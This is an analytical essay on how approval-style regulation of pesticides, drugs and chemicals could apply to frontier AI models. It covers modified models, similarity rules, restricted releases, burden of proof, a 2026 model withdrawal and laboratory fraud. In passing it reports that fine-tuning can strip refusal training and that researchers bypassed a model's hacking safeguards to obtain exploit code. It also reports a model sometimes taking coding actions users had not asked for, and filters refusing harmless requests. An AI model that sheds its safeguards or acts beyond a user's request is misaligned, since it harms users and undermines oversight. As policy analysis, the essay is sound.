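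They think the biggest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they say approval regulation for AI may become possible. US drug regulation started in 1906 without any power to stop most drugs before sale. Review before sale only arrived in the 1930s, as the science of testing developed.

Pesticides are an intermediate case. They meet the conditions less well than drugs do, as the argument over German streams shows, but regulators still approve them. The isolate rule suggests that regulators can partly solve the problem of identity by decree. EPA decided that a new isolate is a new ingredient, then allowed companies to make a case for skipping some of the tests. An AI regulator could treat model versions the same way, but it could not decree a good measure of catastrophic risk, so the measurement condition seems the more serious obstacle.

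### When somebody changes the model

The most common way to alter a model is fine-tuning, or training it further, usually on a small set of examples. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews evidence that fine-tuning can cheaply undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, with little loss of ability. This can happen even by accident, when a company fine-tunes a model on harmless data.

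Modifications can also make a model more capable. One survey measured improvements by how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. It examined techniques including fine-tuning, tools and better prompting. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

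The EU nevertheless relies mainly on compute to decide who is responsible for a modified model. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute with a large model than with a small one. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

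Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the modified version if it uses more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations to do so. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute, or 6 × 10²³ operations, uses only about 3% of that threshold, whether it teaches the model to write speeches or to stop refusing questions about nerve agents. Adding tools uses no training compute, so it doesn't count toward the threshold.

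The European Commission seems comfortable with a high threshold for modifications. Its *General FAQ* presents the threshold as a way to spare most companies the paperwork, and its guidelines acknowledge that few current modifications may meet it. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission can change its approach as the technology develops. Formal penalties are also a last resort. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies.

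A company that crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on the full set of safety duties, including notifying the Commission. By contrast, the original developer's own later fine-tuning never creates a new model, however much compute it uses, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). An EPA-style isolate rule would instead treat every retrained version as new.

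Williams and colleagues suggest an intermediate approach, in which a company would have duties if it modified a regulated model and knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly, or had other reasons to think it had made the risk unacceptable. The company would register the modified model, then show either that the original developer's safety case still held or that new safeguards dealt with the extra risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This approach is quite close to letting a company borrow data from a similar isolate, and the duties depend on what changed rather than how much computing the change took.

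Modified models are difficult to cover because there are so many of them, and many come from hobbyists who can't write a safety case. Williams and colleagues therefore want governments to start with the original developers, who would have to consider how others might modify their models and guard against dangerous changes where they can.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, is even harder to classify. The new model has its own weights and may have a different design, so comparing the two models' files reveals little about what the new one learned from the original. The new model is often smaller and less capable, but it may pick up a dangerous skill without the original model's tendency to refuse to use it.

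### The EU's similar-model rule

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act, allows a form of read-across. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" in comparison with a reference model. The reference model must normally have passed the full risk assessment, though a model released before the Code also qualifies if there is no good reason to doubt its safety. The developer must also know the reference model well enough to make the comparison.

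The new model then has to pass three tests for each risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on quick tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, for instance in how the model tends to behave or how well its safeguards work, that would materially raise the risk.

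*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the Code, uses the example of a company releasing Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on Sonnet, it shouldn't have to prove everything again for Sonnet. This seems sensible because the smaller models are normally less capable.

The developer still has to identify the risks and report its reasoning to the AI Office. For that risk, though, it doesn't need independent evaluators or have to give outside researchers free access to study the model after release. Waiving independent evaluation is odd, since independent evaluators are the most likely to notice that two models are less similar than the developer thinks. If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates otherwise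 required for its best models.

Small differences could also add up. Once a model has been accepted as similar, the Code's definition doesn't clearly stop a developer from using it as the reference for the next one. If each of ten releases were 3% better at hacking than the last, the tenth would be 34% better than the original (1.03¹⁰). Anthropic's old policy avoided this by comparing each model with the last one to go through comprehensive testing.

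The Code is stricter about deliberate changes to a model already on sale. If further training, new tools or more computing time per answer would materially change what the model can do in a way that undermines the developer's reasons for considering it safe, the developer must complete a full assessment before releasing the change. The developer can reuse earlier work that still applies.

### How similar is similar enough?

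Similarity between two models is hard to prove. Suppose the old model completes 50 of 100 hacking tasks and the new one completes 55 of another 100 equally hard ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 19 points better, so the test doesn't rule out a large improvement. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side of the estimate would take about 4,800 tasks per model, or somewhat fewer if both models attempted the same tasks. Regulators of generic medicines already require evidence of similarity, rather than just the absence of a significant difference. The manufacturer has to show that the whole confidence interval for the drug's level in the blood, compared with the original's, lies within set limits.

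OpenAI has a promising method, called deployment simulation, for comparing models' behaviour in ordinary use. Staff take past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, remove the last answer and have GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. An automated grader then checks for content that breaks the rules. In OpenAI's comparison, the only significant changes were a rise in prohibited sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and a fall in bad answers about mental health, from 0.03% to 0.02%. The method can evidently detect small changes in fairly rare behaviour.

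A random sample of conversations is weak evidence about catastrophes. If a behaviour never appears in 300,000 randomly chosen conversations, evaluators can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one in 100,000. But a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have nearly 1,000 cases daily. The sample also may not show how the model responds to someone planning an attack, who writes differently from a random user.

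Comparing abilities isn't enough either. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted in coding tasks, sometimes taking actions nobody had asked for, though it still did so rarely. Two models could score the same on a hacking benchmark and still differ in this way.

The evidence should probably depend on what the developer changed, as it does with genetically modified microbes. A workable scheme might look like this:

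| Change | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| New standing instructions, same weights | Repeat the tests of behaviour and safeguards |
| New tools or longer runs, same weights | Repeat the dangerous-capability tests with those tools and that much time |
| Further training | Repeat both sets of tests, and check whether the safeguards have become easier to remove |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Show that it is no more capable than its teacher in dangerous fields, and test its safeguards from scratch |

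Like hexane, some models would still surprise people. Random full tests would be useful here too, to find out how often the shortcut fails.

### Labels and certified users

A pesticide registration also covers what people may do with the product. EPA reviews the label, which lists the crops, the maximum dose, the protective clothing and how long to wait before harvest. Using a pesticide in a way inconsistent with its label violates federal law. This is stricter than the rule for approved drugs, which doctors in the United States may generally prescribe for conditions that aren't on the label.

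EPA classes some products as restricted-use because they could do unreasonable harm even when people follow ordinary directions. Only certified applicators, or people they directly supervise, may apply them. Most applicators get their certificates from state agencies after passing an exam or otherwise proving their competence, and must renew them. EPA no longer allows uncertified people to apply the weedkiller paraquat under supervision, a change it made after people died from drinking paraquat that had been poured into drinks containers.

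Conditions of use reduce exposure only if people can and do comply with them. State inspectors enforce most of these rules, but they can't watch every field, and some labels are hard to follow. In 2020 a federal appeals court threw out registrations of dicamba, a weedkiller that drifts onto neighbouring crops, partly because EPA hadn't considered how difficult the label was to follow.

Writing a label would be even harder for an AI model than for a pesticide. A farmer buys a fungicide for a few known purposes, but people use the same general-purpose model for homework, tax returns and software. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine. Restricting who may use certain abilities is more practical than listing every permitted use.

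### Restricted releases of AI models

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in roughly the way restricted-use pesticides are sold. Because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software.

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. According to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government had asked for the preview to be limited and knew who was taking part, and OpenAI planned to keep testing during the preview. The general release came 13 days after the preview began.

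Anthropic chose its own customers, so it enforced its restriction mainly through its agreements with them and its power to cut off their access. OpenAI had the same power, and the government had also asked for the restriction. Neither arrangement was much like certification. A farmer who wants to use paraquat knows which exam to take and can complain to a public agency if turned down, while a security researcher who wants a restricted model has to persuade the company.

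In other ways, developers have better tools than EPA. EPA can't physically block a misuse of paraquat once the drum is sold, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request as it comes in. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two larger models in the family, OpenAI added monitors that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, though they sometimes stop legitimate users too. After the general release, OpenAI still reserved the most sensitive cyber and biological abilities for trusted defenders. Software can therefore separate a general-use version of a model from a restricted-use one. This works only while the developer controls the weights, because nobody can recall them once they are public.

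The main thing missing is a rule that still binds the company if it changes its mind. Under FIFRA, a manufacturer can't drop the certification requirement from a label because a rival has started selling to everyone. The EU Code partly provides such a rule. The European Commission lists staged access, such as limiting a model to vetted users at first, as a safeguard developers can use to make risk acceptable. If a developer's case for release depends on that limit, lifting it would undermine the case, and the developer would have to reassess the risk before opening the model to everyone.

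## Who has to prove what

People who want stricter AI rules often say that the "burden of proof" should be on developers. The phrase covers three separate jobs: producing the evidence, persuading the decision-maker, and covering the cost. A law can give all three to the company or divide them up, and the main chemical laws assign them quite differently.

| Law | Produces the data | Has to persuade | Pays |
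|---|---|---|---|
| FIFRA | The applicant | The applicant, before sale | The applicant, including a fee for EPA's review |
| REACH, ordinary registration | The registering companies | Nobody before sale; the authorities, if they want a restriction | The companies, which split the cost |
| TSCA, 1976 | Often nobody, unless EPA issued a rule | EPA | Companies for any tests required; taxpayers for nearly all of EPA's work |
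| TSCA, 2016 | The company, if EPA orders tests | The company in effect for a new chemical; EPA for one already on sale | Companies for the tests and about a quarter of some programme costs |

Under FIFRA, the company has all three jobs. If its studies leave EPA unsure, the product normally stays off the market, although EPA can grant a conditional registration while some studies are outstanding.

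REACH is less strict, because its slogan, "no data, no market", is only about producing data. A company that files a complete dossier doesn't have to convince anyone that its substance is safe enough. A member state that thinks it isn't has to make the case for a restriction. The company has to make its own case only if it wants to use a substance that needs special authorization, when it must show either that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative.

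### The trap in the 1976 law

TSCA originally put most of the burden of proof on EPA but made it hard for EPA to get evidence. To require tests on a chemical already in use, EPA had to issue a formal rule. It also had to find that existing data were inadequate, and either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that companies made a lot of it and many people were exposed.

Suppose companies make 200 tonnes of a degreasing solvent a year, and two workers who use it complain of numb fingers. Nobody has studied what the solvent does to nerves. EPA can't use production volume to justify requiring a study, because its policy was to count production as substantial only at about 450 tonnes a year or more. To require a study, it therefore needs evidence that the solvent may damage nerves at the doses workers get, even though a study is the obvious way to get that evidence.

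In 1988 a federal appeals court decided that EPA could require tests without proof of harm if it had a more than theoretical basis for suspecting harm. But a rule requiring tests could take two to ten years. In nearly three decades, EPA required tests on fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals that were in commerce when it began its reviews.

The law also gave companies a reason not to look for problems. They had to tell EPA immediately if they learned that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but had nothing to report if they never ran the study.

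In 2016 Congress changed what happens when data are missing. EPA used to have 90 days to find a reason to object to a new chemical, so a lack of data helped the company. Now, if EPA doesn't have enough information to judge a new chemical, it has to restrict or forbid the chemical until the company provides more. EPA can also order tests it needs for a risk evaluation of an existing chemical, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. Congress told EPA to order these tests in tiers, starting with screening tests unless it can justify going straight to more advanced ones.

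EPA still has to explain why it needs each test. In 2024 a court threw out an order for a bird reproduction study on the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane because EPA had relied on material it hadn't made public. EPA must still show that a chemical already on sale poses an unreasonable risk before restricting it. It no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction, a requirement that helped defeat its asbestos ban in 1991.

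An AI law could repeat the 1976 mistake by letting a regulator test a model only once there is evidence that the model is dangerous. The EU AI Act largely avoids this, because the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance. California's SB 53 gives the state no power to order a test.

### Weighing benefits or barring hazards

A company's chances of approval also depend on what it has to prove. Under FIFRA, EPA takes into account the "economic, social, and environmental costs and benefits" of a pesticide, so a company can win approval for a fairly harmful product if growers badly need it and have no good substitute.

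The EU's pesticide regulation instead has several hazard cut-offs. The Commission may not approve a substance that regulators class as a known or presumed cause of inherited mutations, or one that is toxic, builds up in living things and hardly breaks down. The regulation's bar on carcinogens, with its exception for negligible exposure, also covers substances that are presumed to harm human reproduction or that disrupt hormones. Exposure may be negligible if, for instance, growers use the product only in a closed system. The Commission may also approve some of these substances for up to five years, but only if nothing else can control a serious danger to crops.

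Potato growers use the fungicide mancozeb against blight. The EU decided in 2020 not to renew its approval, partly because regulators had classed it as presumed toxic to human reproduction. American growers kept using it, and EPA considered its risks and benefits crop by crop.

Cut-offs shorten the argument because a company can't answer evidence of birth defects with a study of farm incomes, and nobody has to estimate how much of the substance drifts into gardens. But the EU may refuse a product that would have hurt nobody.

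A capability threshold for AI works like a cut-off with a generous exception for low exposure. A model that crosses the threshold can still go on sale if its safeguards are good enough. The developer therefore has to show that its filters and security work, however useful the model is to customers.

### Splitting the cost of evidence

If companies can use a rival's study for free, each would rather wait for another to pay for it. If they can't use it at all, they have to repeat it, often on animals.

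Under FIFRA, the company that first registers a new active ingredient normally has exclusive use of its data for ten years. After that, a rival can rely on a study without permission if it offers to pay. This duty to pay ends 15 years after the original company submitted the study. If the companies can't agree on a price, an arbitrator sets it, and EPA can register the rival's product in the meantime.

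REACH requires companies that register the same substance to submit most of their hazard data jointly, through a lead company. They have to agree on a fair way to split the cost, and each pays only for the data it needs. Suppose a 90-day rat study costs €600,000 and four companies register the substance, one of them at only five tonnes a year. That company doesn't need the study, so the other three would pay €200,000 each if they split the cost equally.

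AI developers have less to share, because test results for one company's model provide little information about another's. But they could share the cost of methods and control groups. If a standing laboratory trial cost $6 million a year, four developers could pay $1.5 million each. A company that joined later could pay towards the control group it used, much as a later pesticide maker pays for an earlier one's studies.

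### What the power to refuse does

A company's incentive to test a product depends on whether anyone can block its release. Carpenter and Ezell cite economic models by Carpenter and Ting (2007) and Henry and Ottaviani (2019) for the finding that a company tests more if a regulator with a higher standard controls the product's release.

A hypothetical product has a 60% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the company makes $100 million. If it is harmful, it does $400 million of damage, but the company loses only $50 million. If the company launches immediately, its expected profit is $40 million (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50).

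The company could instead spend $15 million on a test that safe products pass 90% of the time and harmful ones pass 20% of the time. The chance that the product is safe and passes is 54% (0.6 × 0.9), and the chance that it is harmful and passes is 8% (0.4 × 0.2). If the company launches only after a pass, it can expect 0.54 × 100 − 0.08 × 50 − 15, or $35 million. That is less than the $40 million it can expect from launching without the test, so it skips the test.

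A regulator who counts all $400 million of damage won't accept a 40% chance of it. Once the regulator can refuse an untested product, the company gets $35 million if it tests and nothing if it doesn't, so it runs the test. The regulator may never have to refuse one, because the company knows the regulator would.

Refusing a safe product also deprives society of its benefits. Suppose there are 100 products like this one, each worth $150 million to society if it is safe. The regulator approves only those that pass every test, and the tests' errors are independent.

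| Tests to pass | Harmful products approved | Safe products refused | Cost of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | $16.0 billion |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | $4.1 billion |
| 2 | 1.6 | 11.4 | $2.35 billion |
| 3 | 0.3 | 16.3 | $2.6 billion |

The second test is worth paying for, but the third does more harm than good even if it is free, because it keeps out about one more harmful product and nearly five more safe ones. If each harmful product did $40 billion of damage instead of $400 million, the third test would easily be worth it. How much to demand of AI developers therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst outcomes could be, and people's estimates of that differ by far more than a factor of 100.

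Regulators may also be less troubled by refusing a beneficial product than by approving a harmful one, because people hurt by an approved product can complain to Congress, while people who would have benefited from a refused one may never have heard of it.

According to Carpenter and Ezell, the veto also gives even profitable drug companies a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. These companies make more money from new products than from old ones, and the regulator will judge their next drug. This should be a strong incentive in AI as well, since developers replace their best models every few months.

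### Making AI developers show that a model is safe

In 1937 a US company sold a liquid form of a drug for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and over 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024) compares AI with medicine just before that disaster, because developers can largely choose their own tests. It proposes a scheme based on how the United States certifies aircraft designs.

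A developer would need permission to train any model above a large compute threshold. During training, the regulator would write the requirements for releasing the model, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. The developer could release the model only after the regulator had checked the results. This gives the developer all three jobs, as FIFRA does, but has the advantage that both sides know before the tests what would count as passing.

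It makes sense to give developers these jobs because they know the most about the model, can afford the tests, and profit from the release. If outside evaluators had to prove danger instead, a model could go on sale just because they ran out of time. But nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose model is safe, so a law that demanded proof would amount to a ban. A workable law would have to require something less, such as a specified set of results and a credible argument that the developer has interpreted them correctly.

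Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, focus on that argument. They want developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them to outside experts. For a model that already exists, they list three:

- The evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task couldn't do the dangerous task either.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

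Developers also use tests to predict whether the next model will be dangerous, which takes more assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear early enough to act on. A developer might plan to stop when a model can do half the steps of a cyberattack, but one model might do a quarter of the steps and the next might do all of them.

Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers may be able to justify some of their assumptions about misuse by human criminals. Evaluators can, for instance, test with resources a criminal would lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart see no way yet to justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own and might find methods no human would think of. They would halt development if a developer couldn't justify its assumptions, so a regulator who followed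 them strictly would probably have to halt frontier development now. Even without a halt, declaring the assumptions would be useful because decision-makers could see them, as the Red Book committee wanted for chemical assessments.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, would require much less of developers. They would register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose the models' size, training data, test results and known risks. They wouldn't have to run any particular test or meet any standard. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, and the government could suspend a dangerous model's registration to stop its use. Hadfield cites pesticide registration as a precedent, but her scheme is closer to the notices that chemical companies filed under the 1976 TSCA. It has the same weakness,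 since developers can't disclose dangers they haven't looked for. She means it as a first step, to help the government learn enough to regulate well.

Current AI laws make developers produce evidence and pay for it, but don't make them persuade anybody that a model is acceptably safe before release. Under the EU Code of Practice, a developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, judges the model against them and sends the AI Office a report. The office can object, but the developer doesn't need its approval. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed would have barred the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a standard close to FIFRA's. The final law dropped the ban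 and mostly follows SB 53.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government made a developer persuade it, without a law designed for that purpose. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial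 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order stated that it did not authorize any compulsory licence. Just Security, a legal website, pointed out that the president couldn't have created one without a statute.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that used it for defence. Three days later Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both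 models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same code. Outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's account of this. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, complained that the government had offered no report of an expert-led evaluation.

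Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

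OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, but RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September they reached an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for the records. They then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, even which models the framework covers was an open question, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

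Critics with very different politics concluded that the framework was in effect a licensing system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called it "voluntary" in name only, and the Cato Institute called it "a licensing system in disguise". Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the episode confirmed its author's earlier warning that the order would lead to compulsory approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic after fighting with it over military uses of Claude. The Center for American Progress shared some of that suspicion but accepted that the action may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic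 also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law.

The 1976 TSCA required EPA to prove so much that it could rarely act. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted without proving anything in public, and Anthropic had to produce evidence, pay for a new filter and persuade officials without knowing what would satisfy them. A pesticide company also has to produce evidence, pay the costs and persuade officials, but it knows the legal standard in advance and can challenge a refusal.

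The government has a fair reason to keep its hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to do well on them. But it could publish what the tests cover and the score needed to pass without revealing the tests themselves. Anthropic is drafting one possible standard for bypassed safeguards with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If officials had to publish scores like these before withdrawing a model, they would at least have to say which score was too high.

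### Over-caution, cost and free speech

The withdrawal also shows the harm that excessive caution can do. Organizations using Mythos 5 to secure their software lost access to it for two weeks, and programmers now have more harmless requests refused. The Cato Institute thinks FDA-style approval is a poor fit for AI, which changes quickly, but it considers the current improvised process worse in some ways because a formal process at least provides reasons and appeals.

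Deadlines and limited early releases can reduce the harm from wrongly delaying a model. A thirty-day deadline is short compared with the wait for a pesticide registration, and trusted partners can then have the model before the general public does. Wrongly holding back a model is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing one, because a regulator can allow the release a month later but can't recall weights that a developer has published.

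The cost of testing is a weaker objection for the largest developers. *Certified Safe* puts the cost of training the best models of 2024 at over $100 million, and projected that a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027. A $10 million testing programme would be 1% of the cost of that $1 billion model. Smaller companies have more to fear from the cost, and they have other disadvantages too. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that have read the unpublished US framework are large, and that open-source developers were largely left out. Anthropic has promised the government dedicated staff and computing power for joint testing, which a start-up could hardly match. Publishing the rules would remove part of the large companies' advantage, and cost-sharing like that for pesticides could reduce the rest.

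The free-speech objection is specific to AI, and in the United States it could decide whether an approval law survives. In the 1990s the State Department used its export rules to refuse Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, permission to share an encryption program. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, a district court held that his source code was speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional. An appeals court agreed but then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another passage in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to the same strong protection because they are models of expression.

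Others doubt that a model expresses anything. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) argues that a chatbot's answer is not the speech of its user or developer, though the law gives some weaker protection to tools that help people speak. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law can restrict model weights because of what they do, such as enabling an attack, without restricting any message.

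Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build the constitutional protections for speech into any licensing law regardless. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected, decide quickly and get a prompt court ruling. If judges treated model weights like films, Congress couldn't simply make developers prove that their models were safe. It could still make them run and pay for the tests, but the government would have the burden of proof.

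## Whether test results can be trusted

The company that submits the evidence about a pesticide usually also chooses the laboratory that tests it, so a laboratory that often finds tumours may lose customers. American regulators largely trusted both to be honest until 1976, when government inspectors looked closely at the country's largest private testing laboratory.

### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

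Industrial Bio-Test (IBT), near Chicago, ran about 22,000 toxicology studies for scores of companies, more than a third of all the toxicology done in private American laboratories. During a routine visit, FDA inspectors found that the raw data from IBT's pesticide studies didn't match the reports, according to *Testing fraud* (2005), a backgrounder from Monsanto, IBT's largest customer.

An assistant toxicologist there later testified that wild rats got into the rooms and chewed the feet off caged ones, and that some dead animals rotted until their tissues were useless. He also said he had watched Paul Wright, the head of the toxicology laboratory, make up body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the animals. Wright had come from Monsanto and later went back.

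Customers could also influence the wording of reports. In 1975 an IBT draft described one of Monsanto's PCBs, a family of industrial insulating fluids, as slightly tumour-causing. A Monsanto manager asked IBT to write instead that the PCB did not appear to cause cancer, and IBT did.

Histories of the affair often report that officials audited 867 studies and found 618 (71%) invalid. Other counts differ. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983) reports 801 invalid tests on 140 chemicals, though 801 may be the number EPA examined.

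The review of IBT's studies took years. According to a scanned document that appears to be EPA's own summary, reviewers first checked whether the raw data supported each report, then whether the study met the agency's guidelines, and finally whether other studies could fill the gap. The last step was so slow that in 1982 EPA began to assume that every invalid study needed replacing unless the company could convince it otherwise. In July 1983 it gave the makers of 34 pesticides 90 days to show, or promise to show, that their products were safe. Those that did neither would lose permission to sell them. That October, according to EPA (1983), a Chicago federal court convicted three of IBT's former officials of false statements and mail fraud.

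### Good Laboratory Practice

The FDA published rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) in December 1978. The EPA published matching rules for pesticides and industrial chemicals in November 1983 (EPA, 2014). Swidersky explains in *Quality Assurance and Good Lab Practice* that the rules were meant to reduce fraud as well as improve quality, mainly by making laboratories document what they do.

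Before a study starts, the scientist in charge signs a written protocol that fixes the species, doses, measurements and statistical methods. The scientist can change the protocol later but must record the change and the reason. Staff date and sign their raw data as they collect it, and any correction must leave the original entry readable. The laboratory then archives the data and specimens. A quality-assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work in progress and compares the final report with the raw data. Government inspectors also visit, and FDA instructions let them pick studies to audit if their assignment doesn't name a suitable one. Under these rules, Wright's invented weights would have needed invented records to support them, and someone outside his team would have had to miss the problem.

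Good laboratory practice (GLP) covers how a laboratory documents a study. Test guidelines set the study's design. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, agree on many of these guidelines. The guideline for a 90-day feeding study in rats, for instance, calls for at least three dose groups and an untreated group, each with at least ten males and ten females.

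Shared guidelines and laboratory rules let countries rely on each other's tests. A 1981 OECD decision requires governments to accept safety data from another country if the laboratory followed both, as *Mutual Acceptance of Data* explains. A second decision, in 1989, set out how governments recognize each other's inspections. The system now covers all 38 OECD members and seven other countries, according to OECD's *Testing of chemicals*. Governments must accept the study but can interpret it themselves, so the EU and the United States can draw different conclusions about the fungicide from the same rat study.

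The OECD estimates that its chemical safety programme saves €309 million a year. Only part of this comes from mutual acceptance of data, because the programme also includes shared computer models and report formats. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* traces the figure to a 2019 report, which estimated savings of €317.9 million and subtracted €8.8 million in costs. The report also estimated that laboratories need 32,702 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals.

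### What the rules leave open

GLP has not ended fraud. In May 2023, EPA staff became suspicious of two studies from Palamur Biosciences, an Indian laboratory. EPA requested an inspection through the OECD system, and Indian inspectors audited 58 of the laboratory's studies that July. They confirmed that staff had falsified data in most of them over more than three years, according to EPA (2024). EPA normally accepts a study if the laboratory states that it followed GLP, so the false studies had looked acceptable on paper. Once EPA staff became suspicious, though, inspectors confirmed the fraud in about two months, whereas the IBT review took years.

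In November 2024 EPA announced that it would again accept Palamur's studies, though generally only those begun on or after 1 October. By then the laboratory had brought in outside auditors, adopted a whistleblower policy and set up a committee to review protocols.

Honest work can be misleading too. ENSSER, a European network of scientists that is critical of industry testing, argues that the seller's conflict of interest biases how studies are done and interpreted. Some evidence supports this. In 2005 the biologists Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes counted published studies of low doses of bisphenol A, an oestrogen-mimicking ingredient in some plastics. They found that 94 of the 104 government-funded studies reported effects, compared with none of the 11 industry-funded studies.

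Defenders of the industry studies reply that these studies were often larger and followed standard guidelines. Vom Saal and Hughes pointed out that some had used a strain of rat that is insensitive to oestrogen. Complying with GLP does not ensure that a laboratory uses a suitable strain.

Regulators can also miss an error in a study they have had for decades. *Data omission in key EPA insecticide study shows need for review* (2020) reports that an industry study central to the regulation of the insecticide chlorpyrifos left out some of its data, and that nobody noticed for nearly 50 years. The study predated GLP, but even under GLP, retained data only help if somebody reads them. GLP also doesn't make companies publicize unfavorable studies, as DuPont's early PFAS research shows.

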